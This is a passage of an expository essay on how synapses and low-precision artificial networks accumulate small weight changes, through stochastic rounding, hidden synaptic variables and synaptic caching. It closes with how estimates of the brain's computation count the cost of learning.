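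Senn and Fusi kept the perceptron rule but replaced small changes with chance jumps. When the output should have been active but the total input was too low, each weak synapse from an active input becomes strong with probability q. When the output should have been silent but the total was too high, each strong synapse from an active input becomes weak with probability q. If J is the average strength of a synapse over many random outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1, these two events change it to

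J + q(1 − J)  and  J − qJ

So the average follows a perceptron-like rule with small, graded steps, although each synapse has only two strengths. The factors 1 − J and J appear because a strong synapse can't strengthen further and a weak one can't weaken further. They gradually pull the averages back towards the middle, which is a form of forgetting, but learning stops once the answers are right.

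Senn and Fusi proved that if a fixed margin separates the two classes of patterns, this method finds a solution with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of inputs grows. Even for a margin of 0.1 per input, however, their formula requires a q below about 4 × 10^−17, so the guarantee covers only extremely slow learning. The proof shows that chance jumps can work in principle, but not how fast they work. Their test on distorted images of letters was more encouraging: several output neurons with independent random jumps classified about 95% of the letters correctly, close to the best results for the task.

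Some learning methods with two-state synapses still store precise numbers. *On the role of synaptic stochasticity in training low-precision neural networks* (2017) describes a stochastic rule in which the network draws each two-state weight at random from a probability distribution, and learning gradually adjusts the distribution. The weight in use takes one bit, but the number that determines its distribution needs many more.

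### Tests for brain-inspired chips

Engineers who build neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons and synapses in hardware, face the same choice as designers of low-precision training, because using fewer bits per synapse leaves room for more synapses. In *Reward-based learning under hardware constraints*, Friedmann, Frémaux and colleagues (2013) simulated learning on a proposed extension of one such system, BrainScaleS.

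In the task, five neurons had to learn to fire at particular moments within one second, using 1,250 adjustable synapses. Each synapse kept a trace of how close in time its input spikes were to the neuron's own spikes. After each trial, the network received a reward between 0 and 1 for how well its spikes matched the target. The desired change at a synapse was its trace multiplied by the difference between this reward and the recent average. Synapses that had contributed to a better result than usual therefore became stronger.

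Friedmann and colleagues calculated each change precisely, then rounded the new weight either to the nearest level or by stochastic rounding. With 4 bits, neighbouring levels were a fifteenth of the full range apart, so round-to-nearest discarded every change smaller than a thirtieth of the range. They also tested a simpler circuit that detects only whether a synapse's trace has passed a threshold. The table shows the average reward after 10,000 trials.

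| Weights | Exact trace | Threshold only |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 8 bits, nearest level | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 6 bits, nearest level | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 4 bits, nearest level | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 4 bits, chance jumps | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Continuous, with added noise | 0.45 | – |

Six-bit weights performed nearly as well as continuous weights. With 4 bits and rounding to the nearest level, many weights stayed close to their starting values, as expected if rounding discarded most of the changes. Chance jumps recovered about half of the lost reward in the runs with exact traces and about two thirds in the runs with the threshold.

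The last row of the table helps explain the remaining loss. Friedmann and colleagues added random noise to continuous weights, about as much as 4-bit chance jumps would cause, and the reward fell as far as it did with the jumps. They concluded that noise, not the small number of levels, limits learning with chance jumps. They chose the amount of noise by assuming that desired changes fall evenly between levels. If most changes were much smaller than a step, real rounding noise would be lower, and the small number of levels would account for part of the loss.

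The threshold results suggest that a synapse does not need an exact value for the desired change. Testing only whether the trace passed the threshold worked at least as well as using its exact value, except with 4 bits and round-to-nearest.

Chance jumps took more time, as they did on Google's chips. The simulated processor could update 9,552 four-bit synapses per second with round-to-nearest but only 802 with chance jumps, because the processor had no circuit for them. Friedmann and colleagues also cite a digital chip with two versions. The one with 4-bit weights and deterministic updates learned better than the one with 1-bit weights and chance jumps, but used more space and power.

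### Four-bit weights with a separate running total

Pfeil, Potjans and colleagues (2012), in *Is a 4-Bit Synaptic Weight Resolution Enough?*, studied an earlier design in the same family of chips. Each synapse adds up the effects of many pairs of spikes in a small analog circuit. The weight moves to a new 4-bit level when the total passes a threshold, not by chance, and the total then returns to zero.

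In one simulation, a neuron received two groups of ten inputs. Inputs in one group tended to fire together, while those in the other fired independently. The neuron had to learn to give the synchronous group stronger synapses. With 4-bit weights, it learned this reliably enough for a statistical test to tell the groups apart, and with 8-bit weights it did as well as with floating-point weights. The 4-bit synapses accumulated the effects of about 36 standard spike pairs before each weight change, and the 8-bit synapses 12. With fewer than 15 pairs, 4-bit synapses got stuck at some levels because the accumulated change was too small to reach the next one.

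This is good evidence that a coarse strength can be enough, but not that a synapse can do without a finer store. The analog total accumulates small changes between steps, much as a master weight does for its 4-bit copy, but the total doesn't have to be very accurate. On a related physical chip, Pfeil and colleagues measured differences of around 20% between circuits that should have been identical. In simulations, differences of this size did more harm than limiting weights to 4 bits, so they saw little point in adding bits to the weight alone.

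A systematic error was worse than either. The chip saved wiring by resetting the totals for strengthening and weakening together whenever one of them passed its threshold. Spike pairs that favoured strengthening were more common, so the shared reset kept erasing the total for weakening. All the weights drifted towards the maximum, and the neuron could no longer distinguish the groups, even with 8-bit weights. Small biases can ruin low-precision training runs in the same way.

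*Analog Alchemy* (2024) compares ways of training networks on memristors, electronic components whose resistance serves as the weight. Adding up gradients in a separate high-precision memory before changing the memristors worked best, partly because it allowed a low learning rate. The paper suggests two-state synapses with stochastic rounding as an alternative. The randomness could come from the memristors themselves, which respond slightly differently each time a circuit programs them.

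*A compound memristive synapse model for statistical learning through STDP* builds each simulated synapse from several two-state switches that jump at random, so the averaging happens inside the synapse. A network with 10 switches per synapse learned the shapes of handwritten digits without labels, and it still learned recognisable versions with only one switch per synapse.

Other designs improve the learning rule instead of the weights. In *An Adaptive STDP Learning Rule for Neuromorphic Systems*, detection of a repeating spike pattern was as good with 4-bit weights as with finer ones once the rule for weakening synapses adapted during learning. *Stochastic Spiking Neuron Based SNN Can be Inherently Bayesian* (2026) reports that networks with 1-bit or 8-bit weights approached the accuracy of higher-precision networks, and credits part of this to learning rules that use only information available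 at each synapse.

Averaging over extra neurons uses up some of the space that coarse weights save. Hussain and Basu (2016), in *Multiclass Classification by Adaptive Network of Dendritic Neurons with Binary Synapses*, describe an earlier chip with two-state synapses that combined the votes of several neurons to improve accuracy, and so needed more synapses. Their own network kept every weight at 0 or 1 and learned which inputs to connect to each branch of a neuron. It classified 96.4% of handwritten digits correctly, but choosing connections meant averaging each candidate connection's usefulness over many examples, which again requires a more precise number than the weight itself.

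### What synapses would have to do

Stochastic rounding can't make a bad update useful, and nobody knows whether synapses compute anything like the gradients used to train an artificial network. Fusi finds it hard to imagine how a brain would carry out the backward pass, though several groups are working on more plausible versions. Friedmann and colleagues used a reward rule that needs no backward pass, but tested it on a single layer of five neurons.

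The jump probabilities would also have to be balanced. Suppose a desired increase causes an upward jump with probability 0.011, and an equal desired decrease causes a downward jump with probability 0.009. After 500 events of each kind, which should cancel, a synapse with 26 levels has risen by one level on average. Averaging over 100 synapses reduces the random error to about a third of a level but does not reduce the bias.

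Random drift would add more noise. If a medium-sized spine drifted at the rate measured in slices, about one of the 26 size levels every eight hours, the standard deviation after a month would be almost 10 levels for a single synapse. For the average of 100 independent synapses, it would be about one level, which is as large as the change that the 100 events in the first example were supposed to produce. Unless drift is much slower in living adults, a change that is never repeated would have to be much larger or involve many more synapses to remain readable for months.

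Finally, the chance of a jump would have to rise with the size of the desired change. The two may not have to be exactly proportional, since the simulated synapses with a simple threshold learned well. Recordings from single synapses leave open whether chance plays this role. If each pairing of a stimulus with a voltage shift had a fixed chance of causing a jump, the averages from O'Connor and colleagues would imply chances of about 1 in 8 for strengthening and 1 in 61 for weakening. A synapse that had gone through 50 pairings without weakening would then be no more likely to weaken at the next pairing than it was at the first.

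The number of pairings before a jump would also vary between synapses if each synapse added up the pairings' effects and jumped at its own threshold, as in the design Pfeil and colleagues studied. Repeating the experiment several times on the same synapse could help distinguish this from chance, because the number would vary widely between repeats if jumps were purely random but stay similar if the threshold were fixed.

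## Hidden synaptic state as a store for small changes

A synapse that adds up events before its strength jumps has to store the running total. Artificial networks keep a similar total in the master weights, and the forward pass uses only a rounded copy. Chemical or structural variables in a synapse could hold the total without affecting its current strength. Theorists proposed hidden variables mainly to explain how old memories survive new learning, and not all of their models store small changes.

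### A ladder of hidden levels

*Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories* (Fusi, Drew and Abbott, 2005) describes a model in which each synapse has two strengths, weak and strong, with a series of hidden levels for each. The level determines how easily the synapse changes at the next strengthening or weakening event, but does not affect its current strength.

If the event goes against the present strength, the synapse may switch, and it then lands on level 1 of the other ladder. If the event agrees with the present strength, the synapse may move one level down. These are the probabilities for a ladder with five levels:

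| Level | Chance of switching | Chance of moving down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 1/8 | – |

Suppose a weak synapse on level 1 goes through three strengthening events. The first makes it strong, the second moves it down to level 2, and the third moves it to level 3 with probability 1/2. On level 3, a weakening event makes it weak again with probability only 1/4. When strengthening and weakening are equally common, these probabilities spread the synapses evenly over the levels, so there are always some synapses that change easily and some that keep their strength for longer.

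A memory in such a population fades roughly as a power of time instead of exponentially. Fusi and colleagues fitted the signal-to-noise ratio after t further events with

SNR(t) = 12√N / [5n (1 + t^(3/4))]

where N is the number of synapses and n the number of levels. For a million synapses with 15 levels, the ratio starts at 160 and falls to 1 after about 860 events. Fusi and colleagues estimate that background firing causes one event every five seconds, which makes 860 events a little over an hour. Their own figure for a million synapses is 14 hours, but it leaves out the constant factor in their formula.

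A synapse's hidden level on the ladder works more like its own learning rate than a running total. If a strengthening event fails to switch a weak synapse, the synapse stays on the same level, so twenty failed events bring it no closer to switching than one. When a weakening event switches a strong synapse, it erases the effect of all the strengthening events before it. Small changes survive in this model only by chance, as they do with stochastic rounding.

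### Connected beakers

Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, described each synapse by a chain of m linked variables, u₁ to u_m. The first is the strength and the others are hidden. They compare the chain to a row of beakers joined by tubes, in which each variable is the height of the liquid relative to its resting level. Strengthening pours liquid into the first beaker and weakening removes some. Liquid then flows between neighbouring beakers until their levels are equal:

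C_k du_k/dt = g_{k−1}(u_{k−1} − u_k) − g_k(u_k − u_{k+1})

Here C_k is the size of beaker k and g_k the width of the tube to the next one. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before it, and each tube half as wide. The first beaker has no left-hand neighbour and receives the input instead, while the last one leaks slowly into a reservoir. In discrete steps, the first two equations are

u₁ ← u₁ + input − (u₁ − u₂)/8

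u₂ ← u₂ + (u₁ − u₂)/16 − (u₂ − u₃)/32

Suppose all levels are at zero and a strengthening event raises u₁ to 1. After one step, u₁ has fallen to 0.875 and u₂ has risen to 0.0625. After a second step, they are at 0.773 and 0.111, and the third beaker has begun to fill. The total liquid, the sum of all C_k u_k, remains 1 until some reaches the leak.

Liquid also flows back from the second beaker to the first. If a weakening event now lowers u₁ to about −0.23, this flow partly restores the strength. In one simulation, a weakening event had a lasting effect after 5 strengthening events but only a brief one after 50 strengthening events and an earlier weakening. The strength just after the weakening event was about the same in both cases, so only the hidden variables differed.

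In a row of identical beakers joined by tubes, liquid spreads as heat does along a rod. After time t it has reached about √t beakers, so the level in the first one falls as 1/√t. A long memory would need very many beakers. Benna and Fusi reduced the number by merging the second and third beakers, then the next four, then the next eight, and so on, which turns 31 beakers into 5. Merging alone makes the memory fade faster, as 1/t, but narrower tubes restore the 1/√t decay. With m beakers, the longest time scale is about 2^(2m+1) events, so each additional beaker quadruples it, and ten beakers give about two million events.

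Memories that faded more slowly than 1/√t would not help much, because what remains of each old memory adds noise to the others. With 1/√t decay, the variance of this noise is the sum of 1/t over all past events, which grows only as the logarithm of the longest time scale T. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about √(N/(t ln T)), and the memory lifetime is about N/ln N. With slower decay, the noise and the range of synaptic strengths would grow much faster with T.

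The table compares the models for a million synapses. The last two rows use formulas fitted to simulations.

| Synapse | Initial SNR | Lifetime in memories | Growth of lifetime with N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strengths, jump probability 0.5 | 500 | 9 | log N |
| Two strengths, best jump probability | 2.7 | 367 | √N |
| Ladder with 15 levels | 160 | 860 | √N |
| Nine connected beakers | 210 | 42,000 | N / log N |

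For the ladder model, the lifetime grew as N^(2/3) in the simulations by Fusi and colleagues, but their argument for large networks gives √N.

These lifetimes are a reason to expect hidden variables in synapses, but not proof, because a brain could extend memories in other ways. *The Impact of Sparse Coding on Memory Lifetimes* mentions using patterns with few active neurons as one alternative. In the model in *How Dendrites Affect Online Recognition Memory*, capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of dendrites, with no change to the synapses.

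### How many levels each hidden variable needs

Very precise hidden variables would be implausible in something as small as a synapse. Benna and Fusi point out that a synapse contains only tens of molecules of the enzyme CaMKII. They therefore restricted each variable to a limited number of evenly spaced levels. At every step they calculated the exact new values, then applied stochastic rounding to both the hidden variables and the strength.

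With 12 variables, 35 levels each were enough. The slower variables stay closer to zero and need fewer levels, and a version with only two levels for the slowest variables performed almost as well. This helps because the slowest variables have to hold their values for years, and a two-state switch is easier to keep stable than a finely graded quantity.

Twelve variables with 35 levels each still take about 62 bits in total, or 46 if the number of levels falls in equal steps from 35 to 2 across the variables, compared with 32 bits for an FP32 master weight. A synapse can therefore hold a long memory in coarse variables, but it needs many of them.

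A synapse's strength can be much coarser than its hidden state. When Benna and Fusi used only the sign of u₁ as the strength, giving two possible strengths, the signal-to-noise ratio was slightly lower but decayed in the same way. In this version u₁ is also hidden, and it accumulates small changes. Several strengthening events may raise u₁ without changing the strength, until one takes it past zero and the strength switches. A synapse like this would produce the all-or-none jumps that O'Connor and colleagues recorded.

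In *Efficient online learning with low-precision synaptic variables*, Benna and Fusi later designed versions for neuromorphic chips that use fewer bits. They argue that coarse weights harm inference somewhat and harm continuous learning much more. Their beaker model, with seven variables of 32 levels, takes 35 bits per synapse, while one alternative takes 21. The alternative has a 14-bit counter that adds up all strengthening and weakening events. The counter's bits are divided into seven pairs that change at different speeds. An extra bit for each pair records whether the pair last passed its midpoint going up or down, and these seven extra bits together determine the synapse's strength. The counter closely resembles a master weight, because it adds up events exactly and the forward pass doesn't use it directly.

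The beaker model needs strengthening and weakening to balance. Random variations in tube width with a standard deviation of half the average width did little harm, but even a small imbalance made the memories clearly weaker. An additional leak in any beaker would make the memories fade sooner.

### Early and late phases of potentiation

Long-term potentiation has an early phase that fades within hours and a lasting late phase that, unlike the early phase, requires new proteins. Frey and Morris reported in 1997 that events elsewhere on the neuron can determine whether an early change lasts. *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity* (Li and van Rossum, 2020) describes this process, called synaptic tagging and capture. Stimulation temporarily changes a synapse and leaves a chemical tag there. If the stimulation is strong enough, the neuron makes proteins that reach all its tagged synapses and make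 their changes permanent. A weakly stimulated synapse can therefore keep its change if another synapse on the same neuron is strongly stimulated.

The tag is a hidden state by the definition used here, since it affects the synapse's future but not its present strength. The experiments show that it marks a change that has already happened, but not that it adds up changes too small to detect. The early change is not hidden, because it alters the synapse's strength immediately.

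Other evidence shows that a synapse's strength does not fully determine what happens to it next. The potentiated spines described earlier survived longer than their neighbours even though they had returned to their original size. Benna and Fusi cite recordings in which a long series of strengthening events made synapses harder to weaken, as both models above would predict. They also cite a 2015 modelling study in which at least three variables per synapse were needed to describe the experimental findings. The simulations with long lifetimes used far more, at least nine, although some of the slower variables could be in other neurons or brain areas.

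### Synaptic caching

Li and van Rossum propose that synapses collect changes in a temporary form to save energy. Lasting memories seem to require a lot of energy. In one experiment they cite, researchers took food away from fruit flies, and those that had formed a long-term memory died about 20% sooner than the others. Training that produces only temporary memories shortened survival less.

Learning that makes every small change permanent wastes energy because many changes cancel. Suppose a weight goes through 60 increases and 40 decreases of 0.01 each. It ends up only 0.2 higher, but the synapse has paid for changes that add up to 1, five times as much. For K random steps of size η, the total length of the path is Kη, and the average distance from the start is η√(2K/π). The waste is therefore

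Kη / [η√(2K/π)] = √(πK/2)

which grows with the number of updates.

Synaptic caching splits each weight into a temporary part s and a persistent part l:

w = s + l

Every update goes into s, which gradually decays. When s passes a threshold at any synapse, the neuron adds the temporary parts of all its synapses to their persistent parts and resets the temporary parts to zero. *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning* compares this to batching in machine learning, which also combines many small changes before writing them. Unlike a gradient buffer, which has no effect on the network until the update, s contributes to the strength from the beginning.

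Caching could save a lot of energy. A perceptron with 1,000 synapses that learns 1,900 random patterns, close to its limit, uses about 900 times the minimum energy if it makes every change permanent. A small network that learns to classify handwritten digits uses at least 20 times the minimum. If the temporary part used no energy and never decayed, caching would bring both down to the minimum. Under the same ideal conditions, caching saved 80% of the energy in a simulated network of spiking neurons.

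If temporary changes decay or take energy to maintain, the savings are smaller and depend on the threshold. A low threshold makes synapses consolidate too often, while a high one lets changes fade before they become permanent. Nobody knows how much energy temporary and permanent changes really take. Li and van Rossum assume that a permanent change takes energy in proportion to its size, and they treat the energy needed to maintain a temporary change as an adjustable parameter.

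Decay also brings back the problem of lost updates. Suppose s loses 1/500 of its value at each step and the threshold is 5. Steady increases of 0.008 per step then raise s only to 4, where decay cancels each increase, so on their own they never become permanent. They can still become permanent if s passes the threshold at another synapse, because consolidation covers the whole neuron. Random fluctuations would also sometimes take s past the threshold.

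### Comparison with master weights

| Store | What it holds | When the strength or working weight changes | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master weight | the sum of all updates | when the sum is closer to the next coarse value | almost nothing |
| Momentum in ECO | past gradients and rounding errors | when the corrected step is large enough | a small part of each correction |
| Ladder of levels | how resistant the present strength is to change | by chance, at a single event | the level, at every switch |
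| Connected beakers | past changes on several time scales | immediately, then partly back | some of the total, through the leak and rounding |
| Synaptic cache | changes since the last consolidation | immediately, but permanently only after the threshold | whatever decays before consolidation |

The synaptic cache and the two-strength version of the beaker model are the most similar to master weights. Both add up small changes and write them in larger steps once the total passes a threshold. In the cache, however, the permanent store changes in coarse steps, and the strength in use is the finely graded sum of that store and the accumulated small changes. With master weights, the permanent store is fine and the working copy is coarse.

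In both ECO and the beaker model, a hidden variable acts on the weight later. ECO's momentum pushes the weight towards a change it has missed, whereas the beakers pull the strength back towards its longer-term average and so resist recent changes that earlier ones don't support. The slower beakers are therefore more like running averages of the weights than like momentum.

The beakers also don't keep an exact total once their variables have only a few levels. In the earlier example, u₁ should fall from 1 to 0.875 and u₂ should rise from 0 to 0.0625. If only whole numbers are possible, u₁ stays at 1 with probability 7/8 and u₂ rises to 1 with probability 1/16. Since the second beaker is twice as large as the first, the total can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and it is right only on average. An FP32 master weight keeps an almost exact total, which doesn't fade while training is paused.

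Forgetting can be useful, though. Some networks train with weights that are only +1 or −1 in the forward and backward passes, while a hidden real number for each weight adds up the updates and its sign gives the weight. Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues (2021), in *Synaptic metaplasticity in binarized neural networks*, noticed that these hidden numbers resemble the levels of the ladder model, except that nothing makes a large one harder to reverse. They added this by shrinking every update that moves a hidden weight W towards zero by the factor

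1 − tanh²(1.35 W)

At W = 1, such an update is applied at only 24% of its normal size, so the hidden number is no longer the sum of the updates.

They trained the network on six tasks in a row, each using the same handwritten digits with the pixels in a different order. With exact sums, the network scored 97% on the last task but only 8% to 13% on the first five. With the modified rule, it scored 96% to 97% on all six. Exact sums work well when training mixes all the data, as it does for most large models, but they might not suit an animal, which meets its tasks one after another.

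### How to detect a hidden accumulator

Most of the predictions from these models test for hidden state in general. Fusi and colleagues predict that repeated attempts to strengthen a synapse already at its maximum strength should make it increasingly hard to weaken, and that once it weakens, it should change easily again. Such a result would show that a synapse keeps a record of past events, but not that it has an accumulator, because the ladder model predicts the same result without one.

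Benna and Fusi propose a test of whether a synapse changes on many linked time scales. An experimenter would give one synapse a long random series of strengthening and weakening protocols and measure how the similarity between its earlier and later strengths declines with the time between them. In their model, the similarity falls linearly with the logarithm of time, and in models with faster forgetting it falls much more steeply. The experiment would need about 1,000 protocols, and balancing strengthening against weakening beforehand could take as long as the experiment. Li and van Rossum predict that temporary changes become permanent once enough have built up, even without any other trigger.

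A more direct test would use events that leave the strength unchanged. In the recordings by O'Connor and colleagues, potentiation took 8 pairings on average. Suppose an experimenter gives a synapse four pairings and its strength doesn't change. If every pairing has the same one in eight chance of causing a jump, 59% of synapses would still be unchanged after four, and those would need another eight on average. A synapse that adds up pairings to a threshold of eight would need only four more. Thresholds probably differ between synapses, so the test would need several repeats on the same synapse, each starting from the same hidden state.

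Two variations of the experiment could show what kind of store this is. The first would add events that normally weaken the synapse between the two sets of pairings. If these increased the number of pairings still needed without changing the synapse's strength, the synapse would be keeping something like a sum with positive and negative terms. The second would add a pause between the two sets, which would show how quickly the sum fades.

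## How estimates of brain computation count learning, and what its precision changes

People who estimate the brain's computation usually ask how many FLOP/s a computer would need to perform the same tasks, without assuming that neurons do floating-point arithmetic. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a short survey of such estimates, gives a range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. Much of the spread comes from how much detail is simulated. In one set of figures from the survey, simulating a network of spiking neurons takes 10^18 FLOP/s, while simulating the brain's chemistry takes 10^25. Estimates also disagree because some leave out learning, and those that include it depend heavily on how often synapses update.

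### Estimates that count only inference

The most common method multiplies the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second by a number of operations per spike. Carlsmith takes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. In the simplest version, each spike counts as one FLOP because its immediate effect is to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. No multiplication is needed, since a spike either arrives or doesn't. This count covers only a forward pass with fixed weights, so using it as the total assumes that learning adds little or nothing.

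Other estimates start from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. Hans Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye that first processes what we see. He assumed that each of its roughly one million output fibres accounts for 10 edge or motion detections per second, and that each detection takes 100 calculations, for a total of 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as heavy as the retina, so the same rate per gram gives 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

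More recent neural networks that predict the spikes of individual retinal cells need far more computation. Carlsmith scales up from two of them to estimate 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina, and 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. These figures include the computation needed to run the trained networks but not to train them. The retina is also probably much less plastic than the rest of the brain, so even a perfect model of it would be a poor guide to how much computation learning takes.

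A similar estimate compares the visual cortex with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that takes about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten images per second that people can recognise. Carlsmith's middle scenario assumes that matching human vision at this task would take 100 times as much computation, and that the task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith points out that neurons in the visual cortex keep learning, while the weights of a typical classifier stay fixed. Eric Drexler's estimate of less than 10^15 FLOP/s, which AI Impacts also lists, rests on similar comparisons with speech recognition and translation systems.

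Scaling up in this way counts the brain tissue that does the learning as if it were doing inference. If half of the brain's activity served learning, the estimate would include that half, but at the rate of computation needed to recognise images. That rate could be too high or too low for learning.

AI Impacts also estimates how many signals pass between neurons per second and converts this to FLOP/s, using the ratio between communication and arithmetic in eight supercomputers. This gives about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This calculation doesn't count learning separately either.

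### Carlsmith's budget for learning

Carlsmith's estimate includes learning because learning a new task is itself one of the tasks a brain can perform. It allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike through a synapse, the same as for transmitting the spike, though Carlsmith thinks the true figure could be below 1. At 10^13 to 10^15 such spikes per second, learning would take up to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls this one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate.

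One reason to expect a low figure for learning is that many lasting changes in the brain are slow or rare. Adult humans grow at most hundreds of new neurons a day. In adult mice, 3% to 5% of dendritic spines disappeared and formed over two weeks. If 5% of 10^14 human synapses changed in two weeks, about 4 million would change per second. Even at 24 million FLOP each, these changes would take no more computation than one FLOP for each of 10^14 spikes per second.

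But a synapse that strengthens only once a day may still have to keep track of every spike in between, as in the models with hidden accumulators. Some plasticity is also fast. Short-term changes in strength last from hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds, and one well-studied form of plasticity depends on differences of a few milliseconds between the spikes of the two neurons that the synapse connects.

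Carlsmith also looked at what known learning rules would cost:

| Learning rule | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Hebbian rules, which use the activity of both neurons and sometimes a reward | 3–5 FLOP per update |
| Random changes, keeping those that bring reward | less than 2× a network with fixed weights |
| Gradient descent | about 2× a network with fixed weights |
| Benna and Fusi's synapses with several linked variables | 2–30× a network with one variable per synapse |
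| Methods that also use the curvature of the loss | far more, growing steeply with network size |

The figure for gradient descent assumes that the backward pass takes as much computation as the forward pass. In the linear layers of a large artificial network it takes twice as much, so the total should be 3× the forward pass. The range for Benna and Fusi's synapses is very uncertain. In one experiment that Carlsmith cites, adding 30 variables to each synapse multiplied the running time by only 1.5 to 2.

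A learning rule that keeps random changes to a network when they bring reward takes less computation per step than gradient descent, but it needs more steps as the network grows, so its total computation can still be large. The neuroscientist Blake Richards told Carlsmith that humans seem to learn from less data than such a rule would need.

The brain's energy use also suggests a small factor. According to an estimate that Carlsmith cites, neurons in the neocortex use 28% of its energy to maintain their resting voltage, 13% to send spikes and another 13% to reverse the flow of ions that spikes cause. That leaves 46% for learning and everything else. If computation were proportional to energy, learning would less than double the total. It may not be proportional, since a computer can need many operations to simulate a chemical process that uses very little of a cell's energy.

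Several of the experts Carlsmith interviewed were comfortable with 1 to 100 FLOP. Richards suggested about ten times the compute of a simple forward pass. Barak Pearlmutter's best guess was that learning doubles the compute needed. He calls 100 full-precision FLOP per spike pretty pessimistic in *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*, notes from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that published Carlsmith's report. One reason to expect learning to need only modest compute is that a synapse probably stores very little information.

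Rahul Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate counts learning explicitly. For each spike through a synapse, it allows one FLOP for multiplying by the synaptic weight, 40 for the rise and fade of the spike's effect over 20 milliseconds, and at least 10 for learning. With about 1.2 × 10^15 spikes through synapses per second, the total is at least 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Learning accounts for only about a fifth of this, because the forward pass already takes 41 FLOPs per spike.

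Konrad Kording argued for a higher estimate. A neuron contains many more ion channels (the pores that control its voltage) than synapses, and the brain might adjust those as well. Adjusting a synapse or channel usefully also requires estimating how much it contributed to the neuron's firing, which may involve many factors spread across the cell. On this view, estimates should not start from the number of spikes through synapses. If a neuron adjusted 100 channels for every synapse, each as often as a synapse, updates would take 100 times as much computation, even without a more complex rule.

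### How often a synapse updates

To see how much these choices matter, suppose 10^14 synapses each receive one spike per second, and each spike takes one FLOP. The forward pass then takes 10^14 FLOP/s. Suppose also that each update takes 4 FLOP, which is in the middle of the range for Hebbian rules.

| When synapses update | FLOP/s for learning | Total compared with no learning |
|---|---|---|
| On one spike in 100 | 4 × 10^12 | 1.04× |
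| Once every five seconds | 8 × 10^13 | 1.8× |
| On every spike | 4 × 10^14 | 5× |
| Every millisecond | 4 × 10^17 | about 4,000× |

The second row uses the rate that Fusi and colleagues assumed for events that could change a synapse. The last row has 10^17 updates per second, which would multiply the total by about 1,000 even at one FLOP each. How often updates happen therefore affects the total far more than whether each one takes 3 FLOP or 5.

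Some brain simulations do update everything at fixed time steps, but many learning rules don't require it. Suppose each spike leaves a trace at the synapse that fades exponentially, and the next spike changes the weight in proportion to what remains. If the trace was x at the last spike, then after a time t it is

x e^(−t/τ)

where τ sets how fast it fades. With a τ of 20 milliseconds, 8% of the trace remains after 50 milliseconds. A computer can calculate this in one go when the next spike arrives, instead of in 50 small steps.

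If each synapse updates whenever either of its two neurons fires, and every neuron fires once a second, there are 2 × 10^14 updates per second. If the exponential counts as ten operations, each update takes 14 FLOP. The total is then 29 times the compute for the forward pass, but less than a hundredth of the compute for updating every millisecond.

This shortcut fails when the variables at a synapse affect each other in ways that no simple formula describes. For instance, the calcium entering a synapse depends on the voltage nearby, which other synapses keep changing. A computer might have to update these variables every millisecond, unless a simpler rule gave nearly the same result.

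Learning rules that depend on a later reward fall in between. Activity sets a temporary flag at a synapse, and a later reward signal turns the flag into a change in strength. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone* raises the possibility that setting these flags takes a lot of fast computation at each spike, even though the strength changes rarely. The flags might not need much precision, though. In simulations by Friedmann and colleagues, synapses that recorded only whether a trace of recent activity had passed a threshold learned well in most cases.

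### One FLOP count, very different hardware

Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit operations would be enough for transmitting spikes, based on estimates that a neuron's voltage has a resolution of 6 to 7 bits and that a synapse's strength holds about 4.7 bits or fewer. These figures describe signals and strengths in use, which correspond to the forward pass. Carlsmith also estimates the computation needed for learning in 8-bit operations, but doesn't argue separately that 8 bits are enough for it. Experience with artificial networks suggests that they may not be, at least for the value that accumulates small changes.

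A simple model shows how much this could matter. A circuit forms b² one-bit products to multiply two b-bit whole numbers by long multiplication, and works through b columns to add them. If each product or column counts as one unit of work, a 4-bit multiplication takes 16 units and a 32-bit addition takes 32.

Suppose the forward pass uses one 4-bit multiplication per spike. Adding a change to a 32-bit stored value on every spike triples the computation per spike, from 16 to 48 units. If this happens on one spike in 100, the average increase is 0.32 units per spike, or 2%. In FLOPs, the increases would be 100% and 1%.

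Storage is only part of the learning rule. A Hebbian update with a reward multiplies the learning rate, the two neurons' activities and the reward, then adds the product to the weight. This takes three multiplications and one addition, or 4 FLOP. The table lists the FLOP per spike, including the forward pass.

| Update on every spike | FLOP | Units | Compared with no learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 16 | 1× |
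| 4-bit multiplications, 32-bit addition | 5 | 96 | 6× |
| 32-bit multiplications and addition | 5 | 3,120 | 195× |

The last two rows have the same FLOP count, but the last needs more than 30 times the resources of the middle one. Low-precision training of artificial networks is closer to the middle row, because most of its multiplications use low-precision numbers and a high-precision store accumulates the results. If synapses learned in a similar way, a high-precision store would not make learning very resource-intensive. But learning could dominate the total if each change also had to be calculated at high precision. Updating on one spike in 100 lowers the middle row to 1.05× and the last to just under 3×.

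The results also depend on what counts as the forward pass. If each product goes into a 32-bit running total for the neuron, the forward pass takes 48 units of computation, and a second 32-bit addition for learning multiplies that by only 1.7. If a spike adds a weight to an 8-bit voltage, the forward pass takes 8 units, and the 32-bit addition for learning multiplies that by five.

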